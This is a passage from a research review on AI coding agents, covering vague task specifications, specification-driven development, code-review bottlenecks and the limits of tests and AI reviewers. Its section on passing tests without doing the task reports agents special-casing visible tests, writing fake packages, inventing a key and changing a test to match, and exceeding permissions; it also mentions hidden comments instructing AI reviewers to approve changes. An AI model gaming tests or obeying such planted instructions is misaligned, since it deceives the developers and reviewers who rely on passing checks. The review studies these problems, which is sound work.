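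That collapse does not show how much a typical vague request lowers performance, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost always failed without asking questions. They also designed the tasks so that an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. On the coding tasks, the models asked about only about 24–36% of the gaps. An agent that finds each of four gaps 35% of the time finds all four in about 1.5% of attempts, so very low scores are unsurprising.

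*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents miss so many of the questions they should ask. On 419 underspecified programming tasks, 59% of the questions GPT-5.5 asked were needed, but it asked only 15% of all the needed questions. Four models asked 19% of them on average. The paper's method collects many possible questions and writes two plausible answers to each. It then generates three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. If the two groups consistently give different results, the question matters and stays on the list. The model then picks up to five questions to ask, one at a time. This doubled the average share of needed questions asked to 38%. The list held about half of the needed questions, but nearly four-fifths of its questions were unnecessary, so choosing among them remains difficult.

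*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of different kinds of missing information on 48 tasks, over 20,160 runs. It left out, or made vague, the goal, the background information or the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. The share of runs that finished the task within the original limits fell from 76.5% with full instructions to 12.5% when the goal was missing. When the limits were missing, agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs, slightly more often than with full instructions, but never within the original limits.

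Forgetting to tell an agent about a rule may be the most dangerous omission, because the agent can break the rule and still produce work that looks finished. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes a similar problem in server administration, where vague instructions can lead agents to act on the wrong target or go beyond what the user intended.

Three of the four software setups in Huang and colleagues' experiment asked a question in only 8.5–10.7% of the runs with incomplete instructions, while the fourth asked in 26.6%. No one answered these questions, so the researchers estimated the benefit of asking by assigning each run that asked the success rate of the same setup with full instructions.

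| Experiment | Success with full details | With details missing | When the agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asking What Matters* | 43.8% | 23.7% | 36.8% (always asks) |
| Trinh and colleagues, coding tasks | 67–85% | Near zero, by design | 1–9% |
| Huang and colleagues, goal missing | 76.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% (estimate) |
| Huang and colleagues, limits missing | 76.5% | 0% | 3.2% (estimate) |

Agents can recover most of the loss when something forces them to ask, but much less when they have to notice the gap themselves. Newer models may do better. Huang and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-5.6 but not GPT-6 Astra.

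### Specification-driven development

One response is specification-driven development, which Microsoft (2026) describes as defining requirements, constraints, acceptance criteria and edge cases before AI writes any code. In the strictest version, which InfoQ attributes to Leigh Griffin and Ray Carroll, developers edit the specification and regenerate the code from it, much as programmers today edit source code and let a compiler produce the machine instructions.

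Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specification files in more than 73,000 public projects on GitHub, almost all of them added since the start of 2025. They interviewed 21 practitioners, read discussions on Reddit and examined 266 active projects more closely. Developers applied the method less strictly than it is prescribed. They mainly wrote specifications for large new features and skipped them for bug fixes and urgent repairs, which changed the code without updating the specification. In the 266 projects, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit, although this count misses commits made before a file was moved or renamed.

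Some specifications may not have guided the code. In the student projects that *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined, 14% of specifications were added in the same commit as the code they described. In one project, 13 of the 17 specifications were placeholders for details that were never added.

Most of the practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate the effect of specifications from that of better models. One team on Reddit found that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) as direct prompting and took about twice as long, and the team could not prove that the code was better. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) cites controlled studies in which specifications refined by people reduced errors by up to 50%, but that is a maximum, and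 the usual effect may be smaller. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a four-month trial with 14 engineers, which it presents as a demonstration, not a controlled experiment.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that part of the benefit of writing a specification comes from making developers think before they delegate, whether or not the agent reads it. They propose an experiment in which some developers write a specification and give it to the agent, others write one and withhold it, and a third group writes none. If the first two groups did equally well, a few minutes of planning might help as much as the full specification process.

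### Agoda's account

Stern, the Agoda engineer who sees specification and verification as the limit, reports that AI raised the output of individual developers but sped up whole projects only modestly. As InfoQ describes it, his remedy is a "grey box" approach in which engineers write specifications precise enough for an agent to carry out, then judge the result by evidence such as tests instead of reading every line. The engineer who approves the change remains responsible for it.

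InfoQ's article includes no measurements from Agoda. Its figures come from the analytics company Faros AI, which tracked more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91%. This is consistent with a bottleneck outside coding, but it suggests review more than specification. Agoda's chief technology officer also seems less sure that the bottleneck will last. He told FutureCIO (2026) that agents need people to guide them on what to do, but he expects such problems to ease as models learn.

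### Is a complete specification already a program?

A specification that settled every choice would determine what the software does in every situation, as a program does, so writing it would be programming. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) makes a version of this objection to tools that treat the specification as the source. It argues that developers end up programming a model instead of writing code, and that the same specification can still produce different code each time.

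Real specifications do drift in this direction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of those in their 266 projects include some detail on how to build the software as well as what it should do. Three-quarters of these name particular functions, files, data structures or library versions. Some practitioners found that in existing systems the specification can grow larger than the code.

But a specification can be useful without being complete. "Never give the same slot to two patients" takes one line, while the code that guarantees it for hundreds of simultaneous users takes many. A specification can also omit details where any sensible choice will do. *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* recommends a goal, a few examples and clear acceptance criteria for small tasks, and more detail for predictable work such as converting data from one format to another. For exploratory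 work, it recommends specifying only the boundaries.

Building a rough prototype is another way to work out what to specify, and the one Brooks would have favoured. Several of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed started this way because they had only a vague idea of what they wanted. Agents also discover gaps by working. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the written task. Much of what a specification lacks is therefore hard to see until somebody starts building.

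However, trying a prototype doesn't reveal every problem. A manager who tries the cancellation screen will soon notice a missing "undo" button, but probably won't discover what happens when a patient and a receptionist change the same appointment in the same second. The O'Reilly essay adds that slow coding used to give people time to discover that they disagreed. Now a vague idea can become a plausible product before anyone has agreed on what it should do.

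### Are product decisions now the scarce input?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has founded several AI companies, argues that deciding what to build has become the scarce input. One reason, which Trinh and colleagues attribute to him, is that agents can't reach knowledge that exists only in people's heads. *The Bottleneck Moved* (2026), a personal blog post, makes the same case from experience. It argues that the team needs to understand the reasons behind specifications well enough to make decisions without calling the author each time, and that writing specifications faster isn't the answer.

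For *On to the Next Bottleneck* (2026), the venture capital firm Madrona asked 49 product and engineering leaders where their bottlenecks had moved. The clarity of specifications or requirements was named by 49%, and queues for code review by 57%, a difference of only about four people. Unclear requirements also differ slightly from a shortage of product decisions, because a company may know what it wants but describe it badly. Most of the leaders (63%) judged AI's effect on productivity mainly from anecdotes and team mood.

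This testimony can't show that product decisions limit output. If they did, companies should be hiring more product managers per engineer, developers should be spending more of their week waiting for decisions, and the backlog of features that are agreed but not yet built should be shrinking. Madrona's survey reports none of these. It found that 73% of smaller teams had become meaningfully faster without losing quality, compared with 39% of larger ones. This gap would make sense if reaching agreement were the constraint, since small teams need less of it. But Madrona attributes the gap to small teams tending to have newer code and to have used AI from the start.

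The claim that specification becomes the bottleneck is plausible for a team whose agents can build a feature in a day. But the survey gives at least as much support to the claim that review does.

### What a model can't look up

If the bottleneck were writing specifications, AI could already relieve much of it. Nearly all the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study supplied the intent, had agents draft the specifications, and corrected the result. The O'Reilly essay suggests having another agent search the draft for contradictions and for ways to meet every written criterion while defeating the purpose.

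Human review is the weak point, because most tool users read the drafts only partially or had other agents review them. When the same agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can spread to all three, so that every test passes even though the code is wrong.

How much of the specifying AI could take over depends on what information is missing. An agent can find some of it without asking. In the *Ambig-SWE* experiments, the Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Other facts, such as a clinic's rule for late cancellations, are known to only one person, and the agent can get them by asking that person one good question.

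Some questions about what to build have no answer yet because nobody has decided them. Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees sometimes realised that they had left something undecided only when they read an agent's draft. The clinic's manager may never have considered whether a cancelled slot should go back on the app, where patients with smartphones will take it within minutes, or to the receptionists for people who telephone. An agent can point out the choice, estimate how long each group would wait, and perhaps predict the manager's answer from other clinics' policies or from how patients behave. But the choice is about whose wait matters more, and there is no correct answer until someone with the authority to decide has done so.

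## Human review of code

Once the manager has decided who gets a cancelled slot, a coding agent can write the feature in an afternoon and open a pull request. The change then waits until somebody approves it.

### What a reviewer does

Most teams don't let people approve their own changes, and some give each part of the code an owner who must approve any change to it. Reviewers look for mistakes, security holes and unclear code.

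Much of code review depends on knowing the code that the pull request doesn't change. Suppose the new feature frees a cancelled slot correctly, but the app sends its reminders from a list it compiles at midnight. A patient who cancels at eight in the morning will still get a reminder text at nine. Nothing in the changed lines is wrong. The developer who built the reminders would probably spot the problem in a minute, while a newcomer might miss it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bacchelli and Bird in which reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes they were reading.

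*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists several benefits of review besides catching bugs: knowledge transfer, training for newcomers, awareness of what the rest of the team is doing, and governance. For example, if the developer who built the reminders leaves, whoever reviewed the code can take over.

The software engineer Addy Osmani describes this shared knowledge as a side effect of reading each other's changes. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), he writes that review used to keep pace with coding because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write code faster than people can read it.

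### Why queues grow faster than arrivals

A modest rise in pull requests can cause long delays. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day. One reviewer takes them in order and can handle μ a day on average, though some take much longer than others. The average time from submission to approval is then

W = 1/(μ − λ).

If a reviewer can handle ten changes a day and eight arrive, each change takes an average of half a day from arrival to finished review. At 9.5 arrivals a day the average is two days, and at 9.9 it is ten. Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5, an increase of less than a fifth, quadruples the time. Nearly all of that time is waiting, because the reviewer still spends only a tenth of a day on each change. A reviewer with nothing to read at ten o'clock can't use that hour on the five changes that arrive at eleven, and a busy reviewer has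 few spare hours to catch up. If more than ten changes arrive a day, the queue keeps growing.

Adding a second reviewer who knows the code cuts the average time a change takes from two days to about an eighth of a day, if the two share the queue of 9.5 changes a day. If each reviewer knows only half of the system, and 9.5 changes a day arrive for each half, a change still takes two days on average. It would take about one day if both reviewers knew the whole system and shared one queue of 19 changes a day.

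Longer review times alone don't show that review limits how much software a team finishes. As long as the team submits changes more slowly than reviewers can handle them, every change eventually gets reviewed. A team that submits 20% more changes can then also finish 20% more, though changes wait longer for review.

### Chen and Stratton's study of software firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied review times alongside completed work. They used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks what engineering teams do. The August version of the paper covers about 300 million events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar meetings and tasks in Jira, a program for managing work.

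Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. The comparison is fair if the firms would have changed in similar ways without AI. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because adoption dates depend partly on how long security checks, legal approval and trials take. In an earlier analysis for Jellyfish, they dated adoption from when a firm began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. The effect measured from a firm's adoption date is an average across keen and reluctant users, so it is probably smaller than the effect on a keen user.

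Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues (tasks whose code is running in the live product) and resolved epics (whole features or projects). After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Resolved issues and epics rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. These counts could have missed growth if tasks had become bigger, so they also trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average.

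Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version, reports that the average review took 49% longer and that the share of pull requests in which a reviewer asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%.

Chen and Stratton updated the paper on November 14. The new results, which the developer Chris Woodruff described in his newsletter, are less bleak. The November column below follows Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

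| After adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms studied | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished issues | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |

The new estimate for finished issues is higher than the maximum that the August version allowed. The five additional months of data include newer agents, which may produce code that is easier to finish. The set of firms also changed, so the two versions don't show a clean trend. Still, the August paper can no longer be cited as proof that agents add nothing to finished work. The more durable result is that finished work rose only a little over a third as much as pull requests did.

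According to Woodruff, the firms responded by moving people towards review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Someone who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so most firms are closer to the team with two separate queues than to the one with a shared queue. Hiring would help slowly, because new reviewers first have to learn the system.

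Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review stays as slow as it is now, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to about 4.4 times its present level. The levelling off in the first scenario resembles the ceiling implied by Demirer and colleagues' estimate of σ = 0.25. If Chen and Stratton's model is right, the gap between the two scenarios is the output lost to slow review, but the gap is not further evidence for the model.

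### Other explanations for the slowdown

The increase in changes alone could explain the August figure. In the simple queue, 23% more arrivals make the average time 49% longer if reviewers were already busy about 59% of the time. But in that model, extra arrivals lengthen only the wait for a reviewer, not the review itself. In the November version, the wait was 59.9% longer and the review also took 58.5% longer.

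Pipeline Mag attributes the bottleneck in code review to worse drafts. Pull requests had not become larger, yet the share that reviewers sent back nearly doubled. If this is right, the remedy is better code from the agents, and adding reviewers would not fix the cause. Chen and Stratton's model allows for this explanation, since it lets AI change the quality of code as well as the amount.

The labour figures fit this explanation less well. If review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, each pull request took only about 6% more review labour. So much of the extra time in review may be another kind of waiting, such as waiting for the author to make corrections. The rise in comments is also weak evidence of worse code. By March 2026, AI tools wrote 23.3% of review comments at these firms. If the August count includes those comments, people may have written barely more comments per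 pull request than before.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one software company and found little sign that AI-written code needed extra repair work. It compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and received 9% more comments from people, but they went through no more rounds of revision. This suggests that the AI-written code was harder to understand rather than more faulty, although developers may also have given AI the more complicated jobs.

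Stricter rules may also make review a bottleneck. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior engineer could approve changes on their project, and that this engineer reviewed the junior's work about once a week. The junior also said the company had begun requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Goldratt called this kind of constraint a policy, and the company could loosen it by authorising a second approver. This is one account from 21 interviews, so it can't show how many firms introduced similar rules.

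Finished issues could also lag for reasons unrelated to review. An issue counts only once its code is live, so slow testing or a fixed release date would hold the number down. A shortage of decisions about what to build next would also hold it down. Some finished work may never appear in Jira at all. Harjot Gill, who runs the code-review company CodeRabbit, told VentureBeat that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, and that this filter is gone. People who build an idea without first opening an issue add to the number of pull requests but not to the number of finished issues.

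Finally, firms that pay to have their engineering measured may not be typical. Woodruff suspects they are more disciplined than most. In Jellyfish's own earlier analysis of its data, by contrast, the time a change took from start to finish fell by 24% across 1,000 companies as they adopted AI, according to ZenML's *Large-Scale Analysis of AI Coding Tool Adoption and Productivity Impact* (2025). Such cycle times often include coding, which can get faster while review gets slower. Chen and Stratton's design is also better suited to separating the effect of AI from other changes in those years.

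Human review clearly causes much of the delay, since firms would hardly have moved so much labour into it otherwise. It is less certain that review also accounts for most of the missing output, because nobody has tested this by adding reviewers at some firms but not others and comparing their output.

### Reading harder or waving changes through

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Of 377 engineers and leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so benefits from that answer. Other results are less useful for marketing its product. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and only 14% said their organisation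 had clear standards for reviewing AI code and applied them consistently.

Reviewers who can't keep up may read less carefully, but Chen and Stratton's averages suggest the opposite. Reviews were longer, reviewers requested more changes, and bug reports didn't rise. Woodruff, who had written two days earlier that most teams end up rubber-stamping code, withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

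At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less thorough. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

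The two findings can both be true. When a company lets easy changes skip human review, the changes people still review are harder on average, so the average review takes longer even as less code gets a careful reading. Incentives probably matter too, since this company had a public target for merging and none for reviewing. In the August figures, AI reviewers appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, which suggests that few of those firms had handed review over to AI to the same extent as this company.

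Studies of open-source projects disagree as well. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who ran the agent. Among human-written ones, 21.5% had no independent reviewer. Agent-written code therefore gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if they count as the author.

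Working with AI agents may not be the direct cause of less thorough code review. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in projects that adopted agents and 228 in projects that did not. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups.

Lighter review has not yet produced an obvious rise in faults, and some practitioners argue that human review is no longer necessary. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that developers had to undo stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But those two measures miss a great deal. A security flaw that lets one patient read another's records can go unreported in a clinic's app for years, and code that nobody understands causes trouble only when somebody has to change it.

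Developers also have to supervise an agent while it works. An agent may ask permission to run a command that deletes data, and the finished code will not show this. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about this supervision in August and September 2026, recruiting them through social media, referrals and the research platform Prolific. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and people who had rushed. The sample is not representative of developers in general.

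Among respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often, which may be because they use agents more rather than because awareness makes people careless. Most respondents said agents had lightened their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding, and a team that counts only code reviews will miss this work.

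### Limiting what comes in

Inside a company, the person who submits too much code and the person who has to read it share an employer. Open-source projects lack this shared employer, and anyone can send a change to the volunteers who maintain them. An agent lets the sender produce a change with almost no effort, but the maintainers still have to read it.

The maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines. According to *The AI Code Review Bottleneck*, nobody had time to review that much code, though it wasn't necessarily bad, and the maintainers found AI-generated code more taxing to review than human code. The pull request was about 210 times as long as the median one at He and colleagues' company in April 2026, which was 61 lines.

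Turning work away makes sense when reading is the constraint. In the queue with 9.5 arrivals a day, refusing 1.5 of them brings the average time for the rest back from two days to half a day. The programmer Armin Ronacher discusses such throttling as one option in *The Final Bottleneck*. It works best if the maintainers can tell quickly which changes to refuse. A limit on length is easy to apply but would also exclude large changes that are worth reviewing. A newcomer whose good idea is refused may not come back.

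Osmani instead has agents triage batches of incoming pull requests on his open-source projects, and says this has changed how he spends his time. It saves the most effort on changes that deserve a quick refusal. Ronacher doubts that machines can take over the last step of review, because he assumes they can't be held accountable. Anyone who has to answer for the code needs to understand it, no matter how many AI reviewers have approved it.

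### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers learned to recognise bad code largely by writing code and living with the results. If agents write the code, that training may stop. He et al. cite research suggesting that the ability to check and debug AI output is concentrated among experienced developers, that access to AI widens the gap between them and other developers, and that sustained reliance on AI can weaken these skills.

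Reviewers may stay confident even as their skill declines. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The participants were writing code, so the result applies to reviewers only by analogy.

Many practitioners share the worry. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues used a language model to sort 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, and built a theory of how agents affect it. They conclude that a team's expertise and the way it organises review, rather than AI, determine whether review gets better or worse. Their sources are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, so the theory still needs to be tested.

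A direct test would plant known faults in pull requests and count how many each reviewer finds before and after a year of leaving the coding to agents. A control group that kept writing code would show whether leaving it to agents caused any change. It is quite possible that reviewing alone maintains the skill, since reviewers now see far more code than before, though they probably learn very little when they approve code without commenting.

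Developers could lose familiarity with a particular system sooner than they lose general skill. A developer who writes a feature gets to know it almost automatically, and reviewers at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study mostly worked on code they already knew. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, and nearly a third of all pull requests had no human review. Developers can still learn that code by reading it, but this takes time from people whose reviews are already late.

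## Tests and AI reviewers

Teams whose reviewers have fallen behind can leave more checking to automated tests and AI reviewers, which are cheap enough to use on every change. How much human review these tools can replace depends on which faults they miss.

### Where the expected answer comes from

An automated test puts a program into a known situation, runs it and compares the result with an expected one. The clinic's app must accept cancellations made at least four hours ahead, so a test might create an appointment for noon, cancel it at eight and check a minute later whether the slot is free. The computer makes the comparison, but the test needs a source for the expected result. Software engineers call this source the test oracle.

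Here the specification is the oracle, because "at least four hours" means a cancellation at exactly eight o'clock counts. An older version of the program can also serve as the oracle if the new version should give the same results, and so can a general rule. For example, a tester who knows that two patients may never hold the same slot can simulate thousands of random bookings without working out the right answer to each one.

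If the agent that wrote the code also supplies the expected results, its tests can repeat its misreading of the specification. Suppose it took "at least four hours" to mean "more than four hours". Its code will refuse the cancellation at eight and its test will expect a refusal, so the test will pass. More tests based on the same reading would pass too. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites research in which AI-written tests became less accurate and caught fewer bugs when the prompt contained faulty code. Expected results are more trustworthy if the manager works them out, or at least if they come from an agent that has seen only the specification.

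Tests that no agent wrote can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public programming tasks. Leading models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task doesn't specify, so correct code fails. Others check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

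### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared test results with human judgement. According to Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark of real problem reports, runs two sets of tests on each patch. One set failed before the original fix and must now pass, and the other already passed and must still do so. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

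Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

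Many rejections concerned code quality, such as a style that didn't fit the project. In other cases the patch broke something else or didn't solve the reported problem, although every test had passed.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the figure of one half probably doesn't describe current agents. The study is better evidence about the limits of tests, which cover only the behaviour somebody thought to check and can't measure whether the next developer will understand the code.

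### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent that works until the tests pass may find a way to pass them that its user didn't intend. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives an example from a date-handling library. The visible tests used the default settings and expected calendar arithmetic, so the agent wrote a branch of the program around that combination. The tests passed, but the code may fail for anyone with other settings.

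*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often agents do this by making the tests contradict the specification. For example, the task may ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. Among the models it features, the cheating rate ranged from 39% for OpenAI's o3 to 76% for GPT-5.

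*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) instead used 30 ordinary tasks, from a small text parser to an operating system. Agents could see tests of individual features, but tests that combined those features were hidden. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. Nearly all agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but with Claude Code the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap grew with program size. At the 90th percentile, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

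Zhao and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursued the score instead of the goal. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests, but an honest programmer can also build two features that work separately but fail when combined. Either way, the result is much the same for a user who relies on the tests.

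*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) describes agents that had to run a program that needed a package they could not legitimately obtain. The agents usually wrote a fake package so that the tests would pass, and the two systems that ran them mostly recorded a success. In a related experiment, an agent that lacked a secret key invented one, then changed the test to expect a signature made with that key.

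Adding a rule against fake packages to one system's instructions reduced cheating from 16 of 16 runs to 15 of 24. On a simpler system that Matter built, a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem reduced it to 0 of 16. The two existing systems needed further changes to get the same effect, including, for one of them, a prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests. Agents seem to cheat partly because they have no acceptable way to stop and report that they failed.

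*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found specification gaming in every frontier model it tested, most often in Grok 4 and least often in Claude models. Training models to reason by rewarding success substantially increased the behaviour.

Newer models seem to cheat less. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Opus 4.6. A prompt that discouraged cheating lowered the rates to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a larger improvement on a different measure, how often a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. An agent can stay within its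 permissions and still fit its code to the tests, so this result doesn't show how far a team can trust a passing test.

### Could AI replace human review?

An AI reviewer might catch problems that human reviewers notice but tests miss. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review at lower cost. They can look for defects by following data through the whole program, enforce a project's style, and write explanations that spread knowledge through the team. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their work time on review, and studies he cites found that review comments mostly concern style and small improvements rather than deep logical errors.

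Monperrus also thinks it is a mistake to have agents write the code and people approve it, because this creates a long queue and rubber-stamped approvals. He would have independent agents approve routine changes and reserve human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally accountable.

This is a position paper with no experiment. Much of its evidence that agents are capable enough comes from SWE-bench, which scores agents by the share of their patches that pass the tests. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of such patches. An agent that is good at fixing bugs also may not be good at finding them in someone else's code, and its explanations spread knowledge only if someone reads them.

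The claim about defects depends on two numbers that Monperrus doesn't give. The detection rate is the share of faulty changes the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault. A reviewer with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 40 faulty changes and 95 sound ones. Only about 30% of its warnings would be correct, and developers might soon stop reading them. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, about 68% would be correct. The reviewer misses 10 faulty changes in both cases.

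OpenAI's benchmark audit allows a rough comparison of AI and human reviewers, although they were judging test questions, not code changes. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and five experienced engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-led review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. The largest difference was over tests that checked too little, which the engineers saw as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent-led review in 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the agent-led review missed more than half of these cases, which is a worrying weakness in a reviewer whose job includes judging whether tests are good enough. Neither group examined the tasks that the filter had passed, so the comparison doesn't give a full detection rate for either.

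### When reviewers miss the same faults

Monperrus proposes reducing missed defects by running several agents and requiring them to agree. How much this helps depends on whether the agents miss the same defects.

Take two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second catches 80% of what the first one missed, and only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults escape both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% escape and the second reviewer adds nothing. In between, when each reviewer misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that escapes both is

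p² + r·p(1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, 12% of faults escape both reviewers, three times as many as if their misses were independent. A less accurate second reviewer can therefore be a better choice than a more accurate one if its misses are independent of the first reviewer's. If it misses 40% of faults, only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% escape both.

Two copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same faults because they learned from the same data. The problem may be worse when a model reviews its own code. The remaining faults are ones it failed to notice while writing, so it will probably miss a larger share of them than of faults people planted as a test. Monperrus acknowledges that writing and reviewing may share blind spots, and suggests using models from different families and specialised security reviewers. He doesn't estimate how strongly the reviewers' misses would be correlated.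 A team could estimate this by planting faults of the kind its agents actually make and counting how many both reviewers miss.

Unlike human reviewers, AI reviewers are also vulnerable to instructions that the submitter hides in a change, such as a comment telling the agent to approve it. Monperrus says no defence fully solves this.

### Meta's RADAR

Meta has partly done what Monperrus proposes, but only for changes it considers low-risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes submitted per developer each month rose 51% in a year, and that the average change by a person contained 105.9% more lines. These figures suggest about three times as much code per developer. The paper attributes more than 80% of the increase in changes to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

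Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), first sorts code changes by source. Some come from programs that make one fixed kind of edit, such as renaming a function everywhere. Once people have approved the program, its changes need no individual review. AI-generated changes go through three checks, and any change that fails one goes to a person.

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that falls under financial-reporting law, and sources that Meta has not approved. For its main AI editing tool, each type of task also needs a clean record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents and few reversals.
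2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident and ranks it against other changes. In the part of the company with the loosest rules, trusted types of task qualify if they fall in the safest 50%, and others if they fall in the safest 20%.
3. A language model reads the code. It must put every edit into a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. One sign of a bug or security flaw is enough to reject the change.

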